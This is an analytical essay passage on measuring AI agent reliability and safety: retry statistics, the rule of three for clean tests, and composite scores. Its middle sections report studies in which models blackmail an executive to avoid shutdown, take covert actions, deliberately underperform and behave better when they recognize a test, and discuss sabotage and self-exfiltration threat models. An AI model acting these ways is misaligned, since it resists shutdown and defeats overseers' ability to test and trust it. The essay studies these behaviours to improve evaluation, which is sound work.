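Variation can be useful. A writing assistant shouldn't suggest the same story every time, and an agent that knows several ways to solve a problem may cope better when one of them is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving out the comparison of the routes an agent takes when variety is welcome. This means reading outcome consistency separately from the overall consistency score, since a customer who wants a refund doesn't care what order the agent looked things up in.

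Retries can make an erratic agent the better choice. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct result and rejects nine out of ten wrong ones, and the agent gets up to five attempts at each task.

| Result after up to five attempts | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result accepted | 80% | 97.5% |
| Wrong result accepted | 8.2% | 2.4% |
| No result accepted | 11.8% | under 0.1% |

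When a reviewer checks the answers and the agent can try again, pass@5 is a better guide than pass^5. The erratic agent usually gets a failed task right on its next attempt, while the steady agent keeps submitting wrong answers to the tasks it can't do, and the reviewer eventually accepts some of them.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer can recognize a good result and that failed attempts do no damage. Both assumptions often hold for a coding assistant whose changes are tested and reviewed before anyone uses them. They do not hold for an airline agent that changes bookings as it talks, because it may cancel the wrong trip before anyone reviews the conversation. Review also takes time. An agent could save much of that time by flagging its own doubtful results, but it would need to tell its correct results from its incorrect ones, an ability the most accurate GAIA agent lacked.

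An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful as an assistant but too unreliable to replace staff. A developer who argues that retries or human review make up for a low pass^k should test the agent together with the reviewer and report how often wrong results get through.

### How to check a reliability claim

The number of runs per task is the first thing to look for. A single run can't show that an agent succeeds repeatedly, and its score may be the best of several runs the developer tried. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends calculating in advance how many runs a comparison needs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a comparison needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference on the same tasks.

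A score should be reported with a confidence interval, and readers should check what the interval covers. If the claim extends beyond the benchmark's own tasks, the evaluator should calculate the interval by resampling whole tasks, keeping all runs of a task together. Treating five runs of each of 50 tasks as 250 independent results can make the interval less than half as wide as it should be. To compare two agents, the evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference between their scores on the same tasks. Overlap between the agents' separate intervals doesn't show that they are equally good.

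The number of successes on each task is the most informative result to publish. With those counts, anyone can calculate the average, pass@k and pass^k for every k up to the number of runs. Readers can also compare two agents task by task and see whether an agent is more like the steady one or the erratic one.

A claim that an agent is reliable covers ordinary changes in conditions as well as repeated runs, so readers need to know which conditions the evaluator varied. Rewording the requests is a good start because it takes little effort and caused some of the largest drops in the Princeton study. Changing the scaffold, the data format and the day of the test would catch other problems. Five successes on a task with the same prompt and machine support a claim of reliability only for that prompt and machine.

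## What a clean safety test can and cannot show

A reliability claim needs successes that repeat. A safety claim usually depends on harm that never appears, however many times evaluators run the agent. An airline might set 300 simulated callers on an agent, all trying to get into other people's bookings. If the agent turns every one of them away, the airline may decide that it's safe to deploy. Written out, the reasoning goes:

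1. Evaluators saw no harmful behavior in the tests.
2. The tests resembled real use.
3. The agent behaved in the tests as it would in real use.
4. The agent could have done the harm if it had been disposed to.
5. So harm in real use will be rare.

A result such as "no harmful behavior in 300 runs" covers only the first line, and even there it supports a weaker conclusion than most people expect. The airline needs separate evidence for each of the next three lines.

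### Zero events in 300 runs

Suppose the agent does harm with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

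p ≈ 3 / n

The statistical rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the rate of an event that nobody has yet seen. After 300 clean runs, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If the airline's agent handles 10,000 conversations a day, the test is compatible with up to 100 harmful ones daily. Lowering the limit to one a day would take 30,000 clean runs.

The true rate may be far below the limit, and may well be zero. But an agent that causes harm in 0.2% of conversations, or 20 times a day at this airline, would complete 300 runs without an incident more than half the time (0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55).

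The runs also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one scenario often aren't. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, 30 scenarios run ten times each contain only 30 pieces of information. Survey statisticians handle the cases in between with an effective sample size, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario:

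effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because the outcomes don't vary. The evaluator has to assume a value or borrow one from a related behavior that sometimes occurs.

A test that finds no harm may also include harmful runs that the grader missed. If the grader catches only a share s of harmful runs, the limit rises to 3 / (n × s). The judging model that Ye and colleagues tested missed 38.5% of safety violations, so s is about 0.6 for a similar grader.

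| The 300 clean runs | Upper limit | Possible events in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, perfect grader | 1% | 100 |
| Independent runs, grader misses 38.5% of harm | 1.6% | 160 |
| 30 scenarios run ten times each, ρ = 0.5 | 5.5% | 550 |
| 30 scenarios run ten times each, ρ = 1 | 10% | 1,000 |

### Whether the tests resemble real use

These limits apply only to the kind of situation the evaluators sampled. Suppose the agent reads out a customer's home address only when the caller claims to be a police officer. If no simulated caller makes that claim, neither 300 nor 30,000 clean runs will reveal the problem.

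Developers also worry about this for more serious harms. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims its developers did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect behavior across a wide range of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones. Anthropic lists, as one limitation of its assessment, the possibility that some context-dependent forms are harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

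Evaluators sometimes count a model's record in real use as evidence, because no test setting resembles real use perfectly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR agreed with the conclusion but found several supporting claims weak. Its confidence came partly from the weeks the model had already spent in public use without a major incident.

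Monitoring an agent after release provides a large sample. An agent used 10,000 times a day has 300,000 runs in a month. If no harm is reported in that month, and people would have noticed every harmful run, the upper limit on the rate of harmful runs is 1 in 100,000. If people notice only one harmful run in 100, the limit rises to 1 in 1,000, which allows up to ten harmful runs a day. A month without reported harm is therefore decent evidence against spectacular failures but much weaker evidence against subtle sabotage, which an agent would presumably try to hide. This evidence also arrives too late to help anyone decide whether to release the agent.

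### Agents that recognize a test

Test results also don't reliably show how an agent will behave in use if it can tell the two settings apart and acts differently in them. Researchers call the ability to tell them apart evaluation awareness.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Both found tests easier to spot in transcripts of agents at work than in ordinary chats, which is a particular problem for agent evaluation.

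That experiment measured whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted or whether noticing changes what they do. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on behavior. The researchers had models manage the email of a fictional company. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told the model to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said the situation was a test.

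The gap is striking but a bit hard to interpret. Nobody assigned those beliefs at random, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Also, what a model writes about its situation may not drive its actions.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. This is the OpenAI and Apollo Research study in which o3 reasoned about answering physics questions wrongly. The researchers trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding from the user that it had broken a rule, and the rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also changed the model's written reasoning, and found that covert actions became rarer when the reasoning treated the situation as a test and more common when it did not. Schoen and colleagues therefore accept that part of the drop may come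 from the model recognizing tests rather than behaving better.

All of these models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. According to Anthropic's early 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests. But the model's outputs so often included remarks that it was probably being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic still lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

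If an agent recognizes 90% of the airline's 300 tests and behaves well in those because it recognizes them, only the other 30 runs provide any information about real use. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1% to 10%, and the airline can't tell which 30 runs to look at.

Recognizing a test does not invalidate the result if the agent would have acted the same way regardless. So evaluators need to measure how much recognition changes the agent's behavior, not just count its remarks about tests. They can compare runs in which the agent voiced suspicion with runs in which it did not, or build tests from real transcripts so that the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers also suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seem to represent "this is a test", and the model misbehaved more in some of the tests.

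As Kirgis and colleagues point out, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same result as one that never considers it. The agent's written reasoning can help distinguish the two, but it is good evidence only if training has not taught the model which thoughts to leave out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, lists the process failures that Anthropic disclosed there, including that it had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure during training. A model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that looks harmless, so finding nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence of safety.

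### Unwilling or unable

An agent can also pass a safety test because it attempted a harmful action and failed. Suppose a caller persuades the airline's agent to move a stranger's booking into the caller's account, but the agent mistypes the reservation number when it calls the tool. The tool returns an error and the database doesn't change, so a grader that checks the database gives the agent a pass.

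The rate of harm is a product of two things:

chance of harm = chance of trying × chance of succeeding when it tries

Suppose an agent gives in to such callers 20% of the time but completes only 2% of the transfers it attempts. It does harm in 0.4% of runs, so it has about a 30% chance of completing 300 runs without doing any. If the airline then upgrades to a more capable model that gives in just as often but completes 60% of the transfers it attempts, the rate of harm rises to 12%, or 1,200 cases in 10,000 calls. Counting attempts would have revealed this risk, because the first agent would have attempted the transfer in about 60 of the 300 tests.

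Inability is a good reason to think that an agent is safe for now, but a company that relies on it should say so, because the resulting claim is more fragile than one based on refusal. Evidence that an agent refuses to do harm might carry over to a more capable successor trained in the same way, but evidence that it can't do harm won't. A claim of inability also has the weaknesses of any conclusion drawn from failures, including the possibility that the test didn't elicit the agent's full ability or that the agent deliberately underperformed.

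Evaluators can distinguish restraint from inability by giving the agent a harmless task with the same steps, such as moving a booking between accounts at the owner's request. If the agent can't do that, its clean record on the harmful version is not evidence of restraint. We saw the same pattern in the weak web agent that resisted nearly all planted instructions but finished only about a fifth of its ordinary tasks.

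### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report argues for safety premise by premise, in unusual detail. Part of it assesses the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, such as a model sabotaging safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code or copying itself out of the company's control. It covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

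The case has eight claims, and much of it depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If a model can't misbehave in secret, then finding no serious misbehavior in tests and monitoring is good evidence that there was none. From there, Anthropic argues that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. It also claims that its list of threats is sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low.

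Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic had the right answer, but they thought so mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the company's safeguards or alignment training.

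Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the evidence. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

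These judgments are consistent. If Anthropic's methods would have produced a "low" result whether or not the risk was low, that result should barely change a reader's beliefs. METR agreed that the risk was low based on its view of what the models could do.

Anthropic claimed only that the risk was low, so the phrase about ruling out misalignment sets a higher standard than the company set itself. I don't think this defense helps much, though, because the doubt about whether its methods would detect a higher risk also applies to its claim that the risk was low.

 

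Anthropic conceded several of these points in the report itself. It acknowledged that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that their capabilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they get larger. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect METR's conclusions. It has also announced wider access for outside evaluators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

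For at least a year, the argument that models pose little risk has rested partly on their limited capability. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because it judged the models not capable enough, but warned that misaligned reasoning might not show up in the evaluations Anthropic had used.

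An argument that a model is safe because it can't do something needs an upper bound on what the model can do, and evaluators are finding that bound harder to establish as models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, and could not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before in METR's tests. METR still believed that the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

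### Whether weak evidence adds up

A developer might answer that no single test has to establish safety on its own. Clean test results, clean monitoring, good behavior by earlier models and months of use without incident might together be strong evidence, even if each is weak alone.

That is right if the lines of evidence can fail independently. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that an agent is dangerous, and uses tests that a safe agent always passes and a dangerous agent passes a third of the time. A dangerous agent has a 1 in 27 chance of passing three independent tests, so after three passes the odds that the agent is safe are 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

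Now add a 20% chance that a dangerous agent would recognize all such tests and behave well in every one. Its chance of passing all three becomes:

0.2 + 0.8 × (1/27) ≈ 0.23

The odds drop to about 4.4 to 1, a probability of about 81%. More tests of the same kind hardly help, because the odds can never exceed 5 to 1 (1 / 0.2). To exceed that limit, the evaluator needs to find evidence that would still be valid if the agent recognized the tests, or show that recognition is less than 20% likely.

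Much of Anthropic's case has a shared dependency of this kind. Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. The first and last, along with its monitoring, rely on the assumption that misbehavior would have been visible. If the models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, all three weaken.

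The experiments with deliberately misaligned models provide more independent evidence, because the researchers know that something is wrong and can check whether their methods find it. Anthropic reports that the misbehavior of such models was not subtle. That is useful, but a model trained to misbehave may be a poor stand-in for one that has learned to hide its misbehavior. Evidence of limited capability fails in a different way, so METR could reasonably rely on it while doubting the rest. Even this evidence shares the flaw to some extent, since a model that deliberately underperformed would look less capable and less dangerous than it was.

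### Questions for a published safety result

A reader can get a long way with a published result by asking for a few specific things.

- How many different situations did the evaluators test, and how many times did they run each one? Dividing 3 by the number of situations gives a cautious upper limit, which the reader can multiply by the expected number of uses. If the result is thousands of serious incidents a year, the test was too small for the claim.
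- Did anyone plant known harmful runs to see whether the grader or monitor would catch them? Without a detection rate, "none found" has no clear meaning.
- Where did the scenarios come from? Ones adapted from real use or past incidents are better evidence than ones the evaluators imagined, and the publication should name the situations it left out.
- How often did the agent suspect a test, and did it behave differently when it did? A low rate of such remarks is only mildly reassuring, because an agent can recognize a test without mentioning it.
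- Did the evaluators count attempts as well as completed harm, and could the agent do a harmless task with the same steps?
- Which of the supporting arguments would fail together? Five arguments that all assume visible misbehavior deserve little more confidence than one.
- If the case depends on limited capability, which model, tools and budget does it cover? The developer should have to make the case again when any of these changes, and ideally name in advance the test result that would end it.

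## Combining different kinds of evidence into one number

An airline that has properly tested two agents has success rates, pass^5, rule violations, costs, notes on the worst runs, and perhaps the developer's own risk report. It then has to pick an agent, and may be drawn to a composite score, which is one number computed from several different measurements. The information lost depends on whether the score averages over tasks, over different qualities such as completion and safety, or over evidence that deserves different amounts of trust.

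### Averaging over tasks

Every benchmark score is already an average over tasks, so the mix of tasks determines how much each kind counts. In SWE-bench Verified, some software projects supply many more tasks than others. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, recalculated the leaderboard with every project counting equally, and scores moved by as much as 12 points. One entry fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, behind another that went from 78.8% to 78.0%. Both averages are valid, and the choice between them depends on whether someone's bugs resemble the benchmark's mix or they care about each project equally.

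Huang then compared the top ten entries in pairs, with projects weighted equally. To count as better, an entry had to lead by at least 2 points, and the confidence interval for that lead had to exclude zero. Of the 45 pairs, 39 had no clear winner, 5 had one, and the result for the remaining pair depended on the weighting. After an adjustment for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

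An average over tasks doesn't show which tasks the agent succeeds at. That may be harmless if the tasks are similar, but a coding agent that never fixes bugs in one project could have the same score as one that is mediocre in every project.

### Averaging over qualities

A composite of completion, safety and cost needs an exchange rate between them, and its weights supply one. Huang worked out such a rate for τ²-bench, using the rule:

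utility = success rate − λ × cost per run

If cost doesn't matter (λ = 0), Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes out best of the four systems compared. Once λ reaches 0.0514 per dollar, o4-mini overtakes it. Dividing 1 by 0.0514 gives about $19.50, so the older question of which agent is "better" becomes a question about the customer's business. A company that gains more than $19.50 from each completed task should choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and one that gains less should choose o4-mini. (Both models are old now, but the calculation works for any pair.)

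Money makes this fairly easy. Few airlines could say how many completed bookings would make up for giving a stranger a customer's home address.

### Combining evidence of different standing

Test results, expert judgments, documentation and incident records differ in how strongly they support a claim. Suppose an evaluator rates an agent's safeguards from 0 to 3, then multiplies the rating by 1 if independent testers have seen the safeguards work and by 1/3 if they appear only in the documentation. An agent with weak but confirmed safeguards (1 × 1 = 1) gets the same score as one with excellent safeguards that are only documented (3 × 1/3 = 1). The score doesn't show that the first agent needs better safeguards while the second needs its safeguards tested.

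METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report but criticized its evidence, and a single rating would hide the difference between those two judgments. For example, a score of 7 out of 10 could mean moderate risk supported by good evidence or low risk supported by poor evidence.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates 40 capabilities of a released agent, such as whether it limits how long a run can continue, and separately grades the evidence behind each rating. Fixed rules turn the ratings and evidence grades into a level from 0 to 7, and no agent can get above level 2 unless actual runs have demonstrated its safety behaviors. The paper applies this method to 30 public agents, using only code and documentation. Seventeen agents reached level 1 and one reached level 2. The other 12 got no level, rather than a less informative low score, because the judging models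 lacked the files they needed.

The results depended heavily on the choice of evidence. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, compared with 11 of 22 when the evidence changed. Naik and colleagues also revised their rules after seeing the first results and have not yet validated the levels, so for now the method is more useful as a design than as a measurement.

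### How an average hides a serious weakness

Suppose a composite gives weight w to safety and 1 − w to everything else, with all scores between 0 and 1. System 1 is less safe than system 2 (s₁ < s₂) but better at the rest (a₁ > a₂). System 1 ranks higher if:

(1 − w) × a₁ + w × s₁ > (1 − w) × a₂ + w × s₂

Rearranging gives:

(1 − w) × (a₁ − a₂) > w × (s₂ − s₁)

For any safety weight w below 1, a less safe system can outrank a safer one. If a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, the less safe system ranks first whenever the safety gap is smaller than (1 − w) / w. Even when safety gets 90% of the weight, a system can be up to 11 points less safe and still rank first. Only giving safety all the weight prevents this, and the score is then no longer a composite.

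The required numbers needn't be extreme. Agent A completes more tasks than agent B but is much less safe:

| | Completion | Safety | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.815 | 0.77 |
| Agent B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.810 | 0.83 |

Agent A wins by half a point with the first set of weights and loses by 6 points with the second. The two agents tie when safety is weighted at about 0.31. Someone who saw only the 0.815 would not know that agent A scored 0.50 on safety.

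The weights also mean little without the scales they apply to. Suppose each safety score is the share of runs without a violation, so agent A has a violation in 50% of its runs and agent B in 5%. The severity formula from Rabanser and colleagues gives mild violations a weight of 0.25, so if all the violations are mild, the safety scores become 0.875 and 0.9875. Agent A now wins by 0.92 to 0.845 with the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4, because the new scale shrinks the safety gap from 45 points to about 11.

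Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, calls this kind of scoring compensatory because strength in one place makes up for weakness in another. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements. In these documents, a misread letter in a paragraph is usually harmless, but reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 could be expensive. A plain error rate gives both mistakes the same weight.

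### Multiplying the scores

One way to stop high completion from compensating for poor safety is to multiply. For agents A and B, completion × safety gives 0.475 and about 0.71, so B wins comfortably. Ye and colleagues use multiplication in Claw-Eval, the benchmark of office work and other everyday jobs:

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Safety is 1 if a run has no forbidden actions and 0 otherwise. A run that does excellent work but takes one forbidden action therefore scores 0. Robustness is the share of tool types from which the agent got a successful response after the evaluators injected an error.

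The rule works as intended within a run, but the benchmark then averages over runs, so high completion scores can again mask forbidden actions. Ye and colleagues injected no errors in the main tests, which sets robustness to 1 by default. Suppose one agent has a completion score of 0.95 in every run but takes a forbidden action in 10% of them. Its average is 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2) = 0.864, which ranks it above an agent that has a completion score of 0.80 and takes no forbidden actions, because that agent averages 0.84.

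The default for robustness also gives any run without a forbidden action 0.2, even if it completes nothing. Ye and colleagues count a run as passed if it scores above 0.75, so a completion score of just over 0.69 is enough to pass.

Multiplication can also be too harsh. An agent that sends one harmless email to the wrong person scores 0, less than an agent that does no work. If a formula multiplies many conditions, small shortfalls accumulate. For example, if an agent meets each of seven independent conditions 95% of the time, the product is 0.70. This accumulation is one reason gated success on τ-bench was so low.

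When the factors are averages instead of zeros and ones, multiplication still allows trade-offs. A safety score of 0.5 and a completion score of 0.9 give 0.45, the same as a safety score of 0.9 and a completion score of 0.5. Multiplying penalizes low scores more than adding does, but it doesn't set a minimum for either score.

### Setting a minimum

Gating requires an agent to reach a minimum level on a critical measurement before its other results count. If the airline requires a safety score of at least 0.90, agent A is ruled out, however many bookings it completes.

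A safety gate needs a defensible threshold, because a tiny difference in score near it decides whether an agent passes. With a threshold of 0.90, an agent with a safety score of 0.899 fails and one at 0.901 passes. Above the threshold, safety no longer affects the ranking, so an agent at 0.91 can beat one at 0.999 by finishing slightly more tasks.

When an agent's true safety rate is near the threshold, chance strongly affects whether it passes. If the airline tests each agent in 50 runs, an agent with a true safety rate of 92% has about a 21% chance of failing the gate, and one with a true rate of 88% has about a 44% chance of passing.

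Lonkar addresses this by applying the gate to a one-sided confidence bound on the error rate instead of the measured rate. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is safe in at least 90% of runs, the airline would need 29 runs with no violations. For 99.9%, it would need about 3,000. This protects against lucky passes, but a small test will reject some good agents.

Thresholds tend to matter more than weights when a system uses both. In the trial by Naik and colleagues, the thresholds determined the levels, not the scoring weights, so anyone examining such a system should spend most of their time on the thresholds.

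### Whether the weights matter in practice

If one system is at least as good as another on every component and better on one, no set of positive weights can rank it lower. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the order of two systems only when each is better than the other on some component.

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), for example, had seven models run a simulated online clothing shop for 30 to 45 days at a time. Its composite score gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 10% to continuity (attending every working period).

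| | Business | Reliability | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.944 | 0.708 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 |

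Raghuvanshi and colleagues tried two other sets of weights. The top four models and the last one necessarily kept their places, because those five rank in the same order on both business and reliability. Every model scored a perfect 1 on continuity, so that component added 0.1 to each composite score and did not affect the ranking. Only Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol could swap places, and they did when reliability got more weight.

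The comparison with people is much more fragile. Human experts beat DeepSeek by 0.008 with the published weights but lose if only business results count. They cleared the benchmark's pass threshold less often than DeepSeek, in 39% of cases compared with 49%, because their results varied more. The human average also includes three replacement attempts, two of them by participants who had received coaching. Scoring each case by its earliest completed attempt lowers the average from 0.708 to 0.656, below both DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.8.

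Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, also found a stable ranking. They tested 13 models on 800 financial questions that require tools, and averaged nine measures of each run. Dropping any one measure, reweighting the groups of measures or using the median instead swapped at most one pair of neighboring models, and the top three never changed. The top three scores were fairly far apart (0.788, 0.750 and 0.737), and the leader, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the runner-up on all nine measures.

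A stable composite can still be the wrong number to use. GPT-5.4 came third overall but scored highest for factual correctness, so a bank that cared mainly about correctness would prefer it to the winner.

Qwen-3.5-9B came last in the FinTrace table with 0.412, yet it had perfect scores on both measures of efficiency because it hardly used any tools. Those two scores contributed 0.222 to its average. Six other measures were ratings from 1 to 5, divided by 5, so the worst possible rating still earned 0.2. Across the six measures, this minimum contributed another 0.133 to the average. About 86% of the model's score therefore came from hardly using tools and from points that every model gets automatically.

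Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found rankings that were far more sensitive to the choice of weights. They examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks and covers 4,576 language models (not agents). In 10,000 trials with random weights, the top model changed 38% of the time, and 23 models took first place at least once. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

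The random weights included some very lopsided ones. When Sha and Zhao kept them close to equal, the leader changed in only 12% of trials. *StoreBench* and *FinTrace* tested only a few moderate alternative weightings, on 7 and 13 models respectively, so part of the difference comes from how far each team varied the weights. A leaderboard with thousands of entries is also bound to have many near-ties at the top.

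The choice of benchmarks mattered more than the weights. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically (a correlation of 0.96), so equal weighting effectively counted one ability twice. Removing MMLU-Pro dropped the leader to fourth and moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places. The overall rankings before and after still had a Kendall's τ of 0.946 (1 means identical rankings), but they ordered about 2.7% of model pairs differently, which is roughly 280,000 pairs among 4,576 models. A high correlation between rankings therefore gives little assurance about the order of any two particular models.

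Sha and Zhao also calculated how well a composite of two benchmarks can represent both. If their correlation is ρ, the best it can do is correlate with each of them at:

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

A single score combining BBH and MMLU-Pro can have a correlation of up to 0.99 with both benchmarks at once, so averaging them loses almost no information. In a subset of 188 well-known models, a mathematics benchmark and a multi-step reasoning benchmark had a correlation of −0.64, which gives a ceiling of 0.42. Across all 4,576 models, the same two benchmarks had a positive correlation of about 0.5. A composite that is reasonable for comparing small models with large ones can therefore be poor for choosing among similar models.

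### Why the Princeton study leaves safety out

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score but report safety separately, because they consider safety violations a "tail phenomenon". An agent could behave well 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, and an average would hardly show it. They say any worsening in safety should act as a hard constraint.

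The masking proof also applies to the three qualities that are averaged. An agent that scores 0.9 on consistency, 0.9 on robustness and 0.6 on predictability gets the same average of 0.8 as one that scores 0.8 on all three, but the first agent is much worse at judging when it is likely to have failed. That weakness could be the most important one if staff review only the answers that the agent flags as doubtful.

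Still, there is a reasonable case for treating safety differently. Inconsistent results tend to appear in many runs, so they affect the average, and an airline can usually correct them. But rare disasters barely affect the average and may be impossible to correct. Rabanser and colleagues also advise users to change the weights and look at the individual measures. They suggest that an organization could require a minimum level of consistency as well as safety before deploying an agent. This suggests using the average to track progress across models, and minimum levels to decide whether a particular agent is ready.

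### What a single number is good for

The airline has to choose one agent, and its choice implies weights even if nobody writes them down. If it picks agent B based on these two measures, it has given safety a weight of at least 0.31. Publishing the formula lets people dispute the weight.

Separate scores also make it easy to quote selectively. On Claw-Eval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the best average on general tasks, GPT-5.4 passes the most multimodal tasks in all three attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiMo V2 Pro tie for the most multi-turn tasks passed at least once. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Xiaomi could each truthfully advertise a first place. A composite score prevents this only if its maker fixes the weights before seeing the results.

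There is some evidence that composites can capture what people care about better than accuracy does. Naik and colleagues describe CLEAR, a weighted composite of cost, speed, effectiveness, assurance and reliability. Fifteen people who lead deployments at companies rated agents' readiness for deployment, and CLEAR correlated much more strongly with their ratings (0.83) than accuracy alone did (0.41). These ratings are opinions, not records of how the agents later performed.

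Tracking progress over years requires a common scale that links easier tests to harder ones, because individual benchmarks stop being useful once the best models solve nearly every task in them.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known attempt at such a scale. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. One way to write the curve is:

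chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

Reporting only h leaves out the slope of the curve, β. If two agents had an 8-hour horizon, one with β = 1 would succeed on 89% of one-hour tasks and one with β = 0.5 would succeed on 74%. The first would have an 80% success rate on 2-hour tasks, while the second would have that rate on 30-minute tasks. An 8-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a company can hand over any job that takes a person a working day. It also doesn't mean that the agent works for 8 hours, because the horizon measures how long tasks take people.

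The horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) introduced an updated task set, Time Horizon 1.1, it acknowledged that the change slightly altered the quantity it was estimating. Even the updated set had relatively few tasks that were too hard for the latest models.

A tenfold increase in time horizon represents more progress at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time people need for a task goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

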